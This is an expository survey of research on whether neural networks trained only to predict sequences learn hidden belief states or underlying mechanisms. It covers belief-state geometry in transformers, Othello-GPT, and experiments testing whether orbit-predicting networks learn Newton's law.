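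Real networks only approximate this mixture, and Li and Teng show that this can greatly increase their error on rare sources. If a predictor's total expected log loss exceeds the minimum by η bits, its extra error on a source with weight w can be of order η/w. When η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, that is about 10,000, whereas the exact mixture's error would be at most about 14. The extra error can be this large because the predictor can be wrong after an opening that only the rare source is likely to produce, and such openings hardly affect its average loss. Averaged over all sources, the extra error is only of order η, so a predictor with a nearly perfect average score can still predict a rare process badly.

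### Agreeing about the future but not about its source

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem that covers predictions of the whole future as well as of the next symbol. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it for two people who start with different beliefs about a process and watch the same data indefinitely. If the first person gives zero probability to every event that the second gives zero probability, then the first is certain that their probabilities for everything still to come will converge. Solomonoff's predictor meets this condition for any true process that is computable, because it gives that process some weight from the start. Its forecasts of the entire future therefore converge to the true ones.

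The condition rules out some kinds of dogmatism. Someone certain that a coin is fair will never agree with someone certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, because each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects. But people can meet the condition and still disagree about the process forever. If one person is certain the coin is fair and the other is certain it is the coin whose bias fades away, their forecasts will merge even though neither changes their mind about the process.

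### Predicting the next value or finding a program

The theory of inductive inference compares prediction with program-finding directly. A learner receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of a function that some program computes. There is no noise and no limit on time or memory. E. Mark Gold defined success as settling on one correct program after finitely many changes of mind. Janis Barzdins, Karlis Podnieks, John Case and Carl Smith studied alternatives, which Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, compare:

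| Name | What the learner must do |
|---|---|
| NV | Predict every value correctly from some point on, and always give an answer, even on data from functions it cannot learn |
| NV′ | Predict every value correctly from some point on, and give an answer at every step for the functions it learns |
| Ex | Settle on one correct program |
| Bc | Propose only correct programs from some point on, though not necessarily the same one |
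| NV″ | Predict every value correctly from some point on, though it may give no answer at some earlier steps |

Some classes of functions are learnable in one sense but not in another. The exact relationship is

NV ⊊ NV′ ⊊ Ex ⊊ Bc = NV″

where ⊊ means that every class learnable in the sense on the left is also learnable in the sense on the right, but not the other way round. Prediction is therefore harder than finding a program if the predictor must always answer, and easier if it may sometimes fail to.

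Some functions have as their first value the code number of a program that computes them. A learner can find the program for any function in this class by reading the first value. But for any predictor that always answers, someone can write a program that outputs its own code number and then, at each later step, computes the predictor's next forecast and outputs that number plus one, so the predictor is wrong at every step after the first. A different predictor could run the program that the first value names and succeed on the whole class. On other data, that program might run forever without producing an output, so this predictor satisfies NV′ but not NV. Other classes defeat even NV′, because prediction may require waiting for the output of a program that a learner can propose without running.

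Podnieks showed that an NV′ predictor always yields a program. Whenever the predictor makes a mistake, the learner writes a new program that lists the values so far and then continues by feeding the predictor its own forecasts. The program written after the last mistake is correct, so the learner never has to replace it. With an NV″ predictor, the learner cannot distinguish a missing answer from a slow one, so it may never be able to determine whether the last failure has passed. It can write a new program of this kind at every step, and from some point on every new program will be correct, but it may never settle on one.

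In this theory, a program counts as correct if it produces the right values, however it does so. The program in Podnieks's proof consists of the predictor and a list of past observations. Like a perfect almanac, it can give every future value correctly without containing the laws that produce them.

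## Does learning to predict make a network track hidden states?

In most experiments where the hidden process is known, networks trained only to predict observations have learned to track the hidden state. Shai and colleagues provided the first evidence, using small transformers and very simple sources.

### A fractal of beliefs

Their main source, called Mess3, has three states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time, so no letter reveals the state for certain. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A gives the A-state a probability of 85%. If a B follows, the observer's belief becomes about 36% for the A-state, 59% for the B-state and 5% for the C-state.

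A point in a triangle can represent a belief about three states, where each corner means certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle that reaches almost to the A corner, and each other letter does the same for its own corner. Repeating these moves produces copies within copies, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues call this arrangement the belief state geometry and predicted that a trained network would contain it.

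Their transformer had four layers, encoded each position in 64 numbers and read sequences of up to ten letters. After training it, they used linear regression to map these numbers to the three probabilities for every possible sequence. The mapped points reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

A map from 64 numbers to a triangle can fit many patterns, so they also checked that the regression had not created this one. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%, the error was similar. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. During training, the fractal became sharper, and the fit improved as the network's predictions improved. Given Abdullah X's results with untrained networks, researchers need to repeat this last check for each source.

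Mess3 has one serious weakness as a test. The probability that its next letter is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × b(A-state), and the same formula holds for B and C with their own states. The whole belief is therefore a linear function of the next-letter probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal.

### Beliefs that the next-bit odds do not reveal

Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on the source whose third bit is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the two random bits before it, meaning it is 1 only if they differ. The source has five states, and an observer can hold 36 different beliefs about them, many of which give the same odds on the next bit.

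For each pair of belief states, the researchers compared the distance between the true beliefs with the distance between the corresponding points read from the network. The true distances accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances (an R² of 0.95), while distances between next-bit odds accounted for only 31%. The comparison somewhat favours belief states, because the researchers had fitted their map to them. But if the network had kept only the next-bit odds, no map could have separated belief states with the same odds. The R² of 0.95 is therefore good evidence that the network kept information about the more distant future, although its training rewarded only predictions of the next bit.

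The researchers could not find this geometry in any single layer, only in the combined numbers from all the layers, which also gave the regression more inputs. They explain that the last layer only has to provide the next-bit odds, so the network can drop other distinctions before that point. For Mess3, where the odds determine the belief, the geometry was still present in the last layer.

A linear map might not have worked. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the XOR task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The linear representation in trained networks is therefore a finding about how networks learn, and a failed linear probe would not prove that a network had lost track of the state.

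### Why predicting can take more than generating

Although the 0-1-random source and Mess3 both have three states, an observer of the first can hold only seven beliefs, while an observer of Mess3 can hold up to 59,049 after ten letters and infinitely many in all. In the 0-1-random source, the current state and the emitted bit together determine the next state, so an observer who learns the state always knows it from then on. In Mess3, any letter can accompany any move, so even an observer who knew the state would become uncertain again after the next letter.

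*Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) explains that sources like Mess3 generally require an uncountable infinity of beliefs for perfect prediction, a result it traces to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) examines sources in which each bit depends only on the one before. Surprisingly, the smallest predictor was larger than the smallest generator by the widest margin when the bits were almost independent.

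Any finite predictor of such a source has to approximate, and Marzen and Crutchfield's *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) derives limits on how quickly the memory required grows with the accuracy demanded. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained sixteen transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original one. Their predictions kept improving, and so did a probe's accuracy in reading the belief from them. In a single transformer trained for 100 times as long as the original, the probe's error eventually rose again and then began to level off. A finite transformer cannot compute the exact beliefs, so it may have learned a nearby approximation instead.

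Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how small transformers arrive at their approximation. Bayes' theorem updates a belief one observation at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel. They found that attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, roughly adds up a separate correction for each letter:

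belief ≈ π + Σ_i [ P(current state | letter i alone) − π ]

Here π is the belief before any letters arrive. In one version of Mess3 they studied, a state persists with probability 0.7 and emits its own letter 60% of the time, and each correction shrinks to 55% of its size with every further step. After five As in a row, the sum gives the A-state a probability of 90% instead of the correct 81%, because it treats every A as independent evidence even though the first A made the later ones more likely. The next part of the network then reshapes these sums into something close to the correct belief geometry, so the network reaches nearly the right beliefs by a different method from the textbook update.

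A predictor may have to learn reasoning that the generator never uses. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with Sutskever's example of a mystery novel. The author can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to work backwards from the clues. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a predictor with limited computing power can extract from data. Technically, it is the length of the model in the shortest description of the data that such a predictor can use. The area between the training-loss curve and its final value gives a rough estimate.

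In one of the paper's experiments, a program took 32 random bits and applied Rule 30 four times. This rule sets each bit according to its old value and those of its two neighbours. The network was given all but h of the starting bits and had to predict the result. It eventually reached the lowest possible loss of h bits, but the computation needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network tried all 2ʰ possibilities for the hidden bits and eliminated those that did not fit. The program that generated the data did no such search, because it had all the bits from the start.

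In another experiment, the network received part of a random table of transition probabilities between eight symbols, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols drawn from the full table. It first learned to look up the probabilities it could see, and later learned to estimate the missing ones from the transitions in the sequence. Here, too, the generator never learned from examples. The network's final loss matched that of a predictor that does both the lookup and the estimation as well as possible.

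These results support Sutskever's claim that predicting an outcome can require working out its hidden causes. But limited computing power can lead a network to learn something other than the true rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the result of applying another simple rule many times. Those with little computing power did best by predicting the final result directly, probably by learning which patterns travel across the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain level of computing power, networks that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because they had found the simple rule.

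### The most compact model need not be the real source

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) proposed that when several models assign the same probabilities to every sequence of observations, a network tracks the state of the model that needs the fewest dimensions. They tested this on sources that no finite-state hidden Markov model can reproduce.

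One of these sources, the Bloch Walk, emits four symbols. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, is enough to generate it. The best predictor has to remember only two numbers, u and v, which give a point inside a circle of radius 1. With the settings that the researchers used, the probabilities of the four symbols are approximately

P(0) = (1 + 0.275v) / 4  and  P(1) = (1 − 0.275v) / 4

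P(2) = (1 + 0.275u) / 4  and  P(3) = (1 − 0.275u) / 4

After a 0, for example, v rises, while u changes sign and, somewhat, size. A point can be anywhere in a continuous region, and no finite set of classical states can reproduce these movements exactly. The researchers also used a "post-quantum" source called the Moon process. No finite quantum system can generate it, but a more general kind of model with a three-dimensional state can.

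They trained transformers and three types of recurrent network on both sources and on Mess3. Recurrent networks carry a memory from one step to the next. Linear maps recovered the compact state space in each case. For transformers and one type of recurrent network, they also compared how similar pairs of states were in the theory and in the network, and obtained R² values between 0.99 and 1.00. With a classical approximation based on the last three symbols instead, the values were 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Networks with random weights gave poor fits.

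The networks store ordinary numbers, and these sources need very few of them, so the networks were not doing quantum computing in any useful sense. Riechers and colleagues estimate that imitating a quantum computer with 4,000 qubits would take about 2⁴⁰⁰¹ neurons, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The formulas above show that u and v can be calculated directly from the next-symbol probabilities, as with Mess3. The Bloch Walk result therefore shows that the networks represent their predictions in the compact form, but not that they store more than the next-symbol probabilities.

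The finding limits what "tracking the hidden state" can mean, because the geometry of the network's representation depends on the probabilities of the observations and not on what produced them. An ordinary computer could generate the Bloch Walk by updating u and v, without any qubit, and the network's representation would be the same. Riechers and colleagues emphasise this point and conclude that a network can learn a form of world model, meaning here a latent model of its training data, that follows neither classical nor quantum physics. Similarly, representing the picker would not help a network predict the tosses of coin machine B, since a fair coin is a smaller model that predicts equally well. Learning to predict tends to give networks the most compact model of the observations, which matches the real mechanism only when that mechanism is itself the most compact one.

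### Separate parts and interacting agents

The most compact model can still be very large. Five independent sources with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of states, so a belief about all of them together has 242 free numbers. But if the sources remain independent given the observations, an observer can keep a separate belief about each one, which takes two numbers per source, or ten in total.

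Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a network learns a separate belief about each source or one joint belief about all of them. They ran three Mess3 sources and two Bloch Walks side by side and replaced each combination of five symbols with a single token from a list of 432. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's representation. Separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions to reach that level, and a joint belief would need 135. The representations of the five parts also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so the network could update one with little effect on the others. A network four times as wide gave similar results, although it had enough room for the joint belief.

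The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs about each source inaccurate. A token that fits what an observer expects from one source is more likely to be genuine, so it is also better evidence about the other four. Even so, within a few hundred training steps the networks compressed their representations to about ten dimensions. When there was a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions to improve their predictions. The networks have an inductive bias towards treating the world as separate parts, strong enough to make them less accurate early in training. Locatello and colleagues' theorem implies that a bias of this kind is needed, but this one helps only when the world really does divide in this way.

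The parts can also influence each other. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the joint behaviour of two simulated agents, each of which received the other's actions as input. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. They also replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those the new belief implied. The network was therefore using the information the probes had found, although the researchers could not steer its predictions this way for every pair of agents they tried.

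In a larger version, up to five agents passed messages around a ring, as in the game of telephone. For N agents, separate beliefs have 8N free numbers and a joint belief has 9ᴺ − 1. With five agents, that is 40 for separate beliefs and 59,048 for a joint belief. Many of these numbers vary little, so Ehrlich and colleagues again counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation. Joint beliefs about three, four and five agents would need 19, 52 and 124 dimensions. The networks' counts were within one dimension of the much lower counts for separate beliefs.

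Separate beliefs about the two agents are enough only if the observer sees what passes between them. In another experiment, the researchers removed one agent's actions from the data. The correct belief then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because the observer had to track which of the agents' states went together. The number of dimensions in the networks rose from 16 to 27 on average. Hiding part of a simple system can therefore make it harder to predict.

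Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of observations can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. Finding two separate beliefs inside a network therefore does not prove that two agents produced the data. A process may have several such descriptions, and it is not yet clear which one a network will learn.

### Language models and natural text

All these networks were small and had trained on the same source they were tested on. Balcells and colleagues instead gave six existing open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these sources, so those 30 are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. A language model given such a sequence has to infer both the kind of source and its current state. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes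 fitted to the last 5,000 positions reached peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled beliefs failed.

For two of the four families of sources, the probes recovered more about the belief than the next-letter odds could explain. When the researchers changed the represented belief, the predictions shifted to match the new one, which did not happen when they inserted an unrelated random belief. They could not establish whether the information beyond the next-letter odds affects later predictions. They also chose sources with little randomness and distinctive belief geometries. The smallest language model predicted some of these sources no better than a predictor that uses only the last letter.

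Natural text is a harder test because nobody knows its hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its representation in one of eight directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million parameters only on the resulting text. A probe of this network identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was produced. The probe's R² for the full belief state was 0.49.

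Much of this success did not depend on knowing how the hidden state changes. Jerpelea trained another network on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, and its R² on the original text was still 0.41. Both networks could recognise the traces that each direction leaves in the wording. Knowledge of the ring added only about 0.08 to R², and this advantage disappeared before the first change of direction in each document, where the ring doesn't help. But the first network did learn something about the ring. When Jerpelea looked for a circle in its average representations of the eight directions, the true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders. In the other network, the true order fitted no better than most.

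To compute the correct beliefs for a probe, researchers must already know the process that generates the data. For real language, they would also have to discover the hidden variables. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in language models, where the process that generated the text is unknown. It presents its findings as preliminary and leaves open whether language models hold such beliefs about, for example, the grammatical role of a word. Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief about the states behind natural language would have more dimensions than a network's representation, so a language model could store it only in compressed form.

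The experiments also test state tracking much more thoroughly than mechanism recovery. The researchers did not test whether their networks could adjust to a known change in a source's rules or use what they had learned for a different task. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of epiplexity, which measures how much structure a network has learned but not whether that structure will be useful elsewhere.

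## Did networks trained to predict orbits and games learn the laws behind them?

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a system that predicts well has learned the process behind its data, because astronomers have calculated them in two very different ways. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force that acts between any two masses and weakens with the square of the distance. In recent experiments, researchers have trained networks to predict orbits and then tested whether the networks had learned Newton's force. Others have tested whether networks trained to predict the moves of a game represent the board.

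### Two ways to calculate the same orbit

Kepler's method treats the orbit as a fixed curve. Let a be half the length of the ellipse, e its eccentricity (0 for a circle, and nearer 1 for a longer, thinner ellipse) and T the time the planet takes to go round once. To find the planet at a time t after its closest approach to the Sun, one solves Kepler's equation for an angle E:

E − e · sin E = 2πt / T

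With the Sun at (0, 0), the planet's position is then

x = a(cos E − e)  and  y = a√(1 − e²) · sin E

Newton's method builds the orbit one short step at a time. Write r for the planet's position, Δt for the length of a step, M for the Sun's mass and G for the gravitational constant. Then

r_next ≈ 2 · r_now − r_before − Δt² · GM · r_now / |r_now|³

The first two terms repeat the planet's last step, and the remaining one adds the effect of the Sun's pull.

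For a single planet, both methods give the same positions if Newton's steps are short enough, so you can't tell from accurate predictions which method a predictor uses. But Kepler's method doesn't include force, so someone who knows only the ellipse would still have to work out how strongly the Sun pulls on the planet.

### How the inductive bias probe works

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler's laws do, had also learned Newton's laws. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the coordinates of every body at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error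 was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

This accuracy does not show how the network would handle a different question about the same orbits. A learner that has seen only a few examples of something new has to extrapolate, and its inductive bias determines how. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network which has learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate from the quantities that matter in it, namely masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Their inductive bias probe tests this in six steps:

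1. Choose a "world model" to test for, which here means a rule that assigns a state to every input sequence.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state. For the orbits, there were 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training on a new task and adjusts the network's existing weights.
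4. Collect every copy's predictions for the same set of new inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how well the prediction for one matches the prediction for the other across all the copies. Inputs with the same state should always match, and inputs with different states often should not.
6. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true states.

Unlike the earlier probes, this one measures what the network learns next, so it comes closer to testing whether the network has recovered the mechanism behind the data. The orbit network did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

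### Five samples, five false laws

Vafa and colleagues also tested for Newton's force directly. They fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force poorly at the rest.

Not learning the inverse-square law cannot fully explain this failure. The researchers scaled the forces so that the largest force on each orbit had length 1. The Earth's orbit is almost circular, so its scaled force is an arrow of nearly constant length that points at the Sun. A model could predict this force almost correctly without learning how gravity depends on distance, as long as it could compute the Sun's direction from the planet's position.

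In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them. The search returned these formulas instead:

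| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five omit the distance. The oracle predicted each force from the two labelled examples with the most similar true states, and the same search, run on its predictions, found Newton's law every time.

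Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the same fine-tuned network made all these predictions, and only the points used to search for a formula changed. The five formulas are better evidence that no short formula describes the network's predictions than that the network contains five laws.

They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were also poor. Their training data certainly included Newton's law, so being able to state the law did not ensure that they could recognise it in a column of numbers.

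Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, cite the orbit result to warn brain scientists that a network can fail to recover the process that generated all its training data, even when that process is simple. In MIT's article on the orbit work, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

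### Boards that allow the same moves

The best-known evidence for the opposite view came from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's tiles, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model has 25 million parameters and that over 99% of its predicted moves are legal.

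Probes could read the whole board from the network's representation. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was enough if it labelled each tile "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when researchers edited the represented board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

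The edits are stronger evidence than the probes because they show that the network used the information the probes had found. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score means little until we know how much simple features of the input would already predict. In Othello they predict a lot, because tiles never leave the board, so a list of the moves shows which squares are occupied and only the colours have to be calculated.

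*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* raised doubts in 2024. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns and could find shortest routes. But they often treated two journeys ending at the same junction differently, even though both should allow the same onward routes. A street map reconstructed from their output contained streets that do not exist. Vafa summed up the consequence as "incoherence implies fragility", because the networks' navigation broke down when the researchers added detours.

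The inductive bias probe extends this approach to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues applied it to Othello and to a "lattice", a row of five positions where a walker can step left or right or stay put. They gave each state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on 100 labelled sequences at a time, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to new sequences that led to the same state. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 means the network did no better than an uninformative one.

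| Network | Lattice, same state treated alike | Lattice, different states told apart | Othello, same board treated alike | Othello, different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

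Every pre-trained network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time, so these scores measure something that predictive accuracy does not. The transformer did worst on the lattice, possibly because it can reread the earlier steps instead of carrying the position forward in memory. In Othello, training on 20 million games did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

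Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves. In the lattice, the three middle positions all allow the same steps, and in Othello many different boards allow the same moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for boards with the same ones. All five networks showed this gap in both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, its drawing was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves.

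Even so, the networks learned something about the board from pre-training. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned them to predict which colour had more tiles. The pre-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pre-training. Its advantage on two other questions about the board was smaller.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both the successful probes and the poor scores. Suppose a square makes no difference to move 21 but will matter at move 30. Training does not directly reward the network for representing that square when it predicts move 21, but it can encourage this indirectly in two ways. When the network predicts move 30, it can use what it computed when predicting move 21, so representing the square early may help. The network also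 uses the same weights at every move, so training it to represent the square when it matters will tend to make it represent the square at other times too.

Rofin and colleagues measured how much each of these routes contributed during training. For squares that do not affect the next move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while both indirect ones were positive. Compared with squares that do affect the next move, these squares had roughly half the total contribution, and probes read them less accurately, though still better than chance. This is compatible with the belief-state experiments, in which small transformers also kept information that could not be recovered from the next-symbol probabilities. A network trained on prediction does learn about the rest of the state, but less reliably than about the part it needs for the next prediction.

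### Choosing between Kepler and Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to three design choices. One is how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 cells and gave each cell its own token. Before training, the network has no information about which cells are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, the best linear map from the network's numerical codes for these tokens to the coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. On this map, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds.

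They studied the problem further with simulated sine waves. The error of the map grew with the number of cells V and shrank with the number of training tokens D, roughly as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of cells therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. Liu and colleagues go too far when they call a poor map a deal breaker on the grounds that calculating a force requires knowing distances. They acknowledge that the network could store positions in a nonlinear form, and its accurate predictions show that it had learned a good deal about which cells are close together.

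The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to error accumulation, the second of their three problems: the network's small errors build up over many steps, and the simulated planet can fly into the Sun or off to infinity. To make the network less sensitive to small errors, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training. With the best amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate predictions than tokens for every amount of data they tried.

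With these two changes, the network predicted well but still did not represent force precisely. The decisive change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can see. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and the shape of the ellipse, described by its length, width and a vector pointing towards the closest approach.

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range prediction |
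|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

The network was Newtonian when given two positions and Keplerian when given a hundred, and the Keplerian network predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve to the whole history is less sensitive to noise than stepping forward from the last two points. In Newton's formula, if each of the two positions has an independent error of size s, then 2 · r_now − r_before has an error of about 2.2s, and the next step adds more. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred points averages out most of these errors.

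Rounding has a similar effect in the data of Vafa and colleagues. In one week, the Sun's pull moves the Earth about 0.0145 AU, or about the width of one cell, from where it would be if it repeated its previous step. Jupiter's displacement is about 1/27 of a cell, so three successive weekly positions contain almost no information about the force. A network has to combine many observations to predict Jupiter's orbit well, and fitting a curve is an effective way to do so.

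Liu and colleagues chose a context of 2 because they knew that in Newtonian mechanics the next position depends only on the current one and the one before. A natural objection is that this builds in the answer. By Newton's formula, the pull is roughly what remains after subtracting 2 · r_now − r_before from the next position, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions is already close to calculating the force. Liu and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that their assumption, called locality, is much weaker than assuming gravity. The network still had to learn that the pull is towards the Sun and that it weakens with the square of the distance.

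A context of 2 was also enough only because every star in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its star is. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a network would need at least a third position to work out the strength of the pull. The Newtonian network had learned how stars of one mass attract planets, which is only part of Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network of this kind would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

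The experiment shows that a small change in design can determine which of two equivalent descriptions a network learns. It also shows that predicting well can conflict with identifying the underlying law, because someone who did not know Newton's law and chose the context length that gave the best predictions would have picked the Keplerian network.

### Does fine-tuning test what a network knows?

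In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but also used a linear probe to estimate the force from the network's activations, keeping the network's weights fixed. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation with the true force was 0.05.

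Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the network's later layers most and weakened its representations of speed and distance, but not of mass. They blame the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. This criticism fits the test on our own solar system, but it fits the five false laws less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe drawing those 10,000 systems with the same range of star masses as in the original training.

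Internò and colleagues also claim to have recovered the inverse-square law from the fixed network, but the evidence is weaker. Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave several candidate formulas. The one they prefer is 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and two simpler candidates contain no inverse square. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation for Venus was about 0.4, and its estimates for Uranus were off by about 70%. The network's representation contains a good approximation to the force over much of its range, but not the law itself.

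Their experiments with simulated fluids show that fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In networks that had failed to learn the dynamics of an exploding star, probes for its energy reached correlations of about 0.2 at most. Full fine-tuning raised the figure to 0.71, but it did so by teaching the network the answer from new examples.

Vafa and colleagues can reasonably reply that they set out to test how a network learns, not what its representation contains. A physicist who knows Newton's law can use it to make sense of a few new measurements without losing concepts such as distance. If a network's representation of force disappears as soon as the network is trained on a related task, the network can't use that knowledge the way scientists use theirs. But the failure after full fine-tuning depends on the training method as well as the network. When Internò and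 colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, the correlation was 0.65.

The network's design also matters. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned orbit predictors with about 109 million parameters on 25 force measurements per orbit. They then scored how closely the directions of the predicted and true forces agreed. The score is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. An ordinary next-token predictor scored 0.34 on average. One that received positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its own representation would change, scored 0.54. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without training the networks further, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. Each figure comes from a single pre-trained network, so the difference between the two networks could partly reflect chance.

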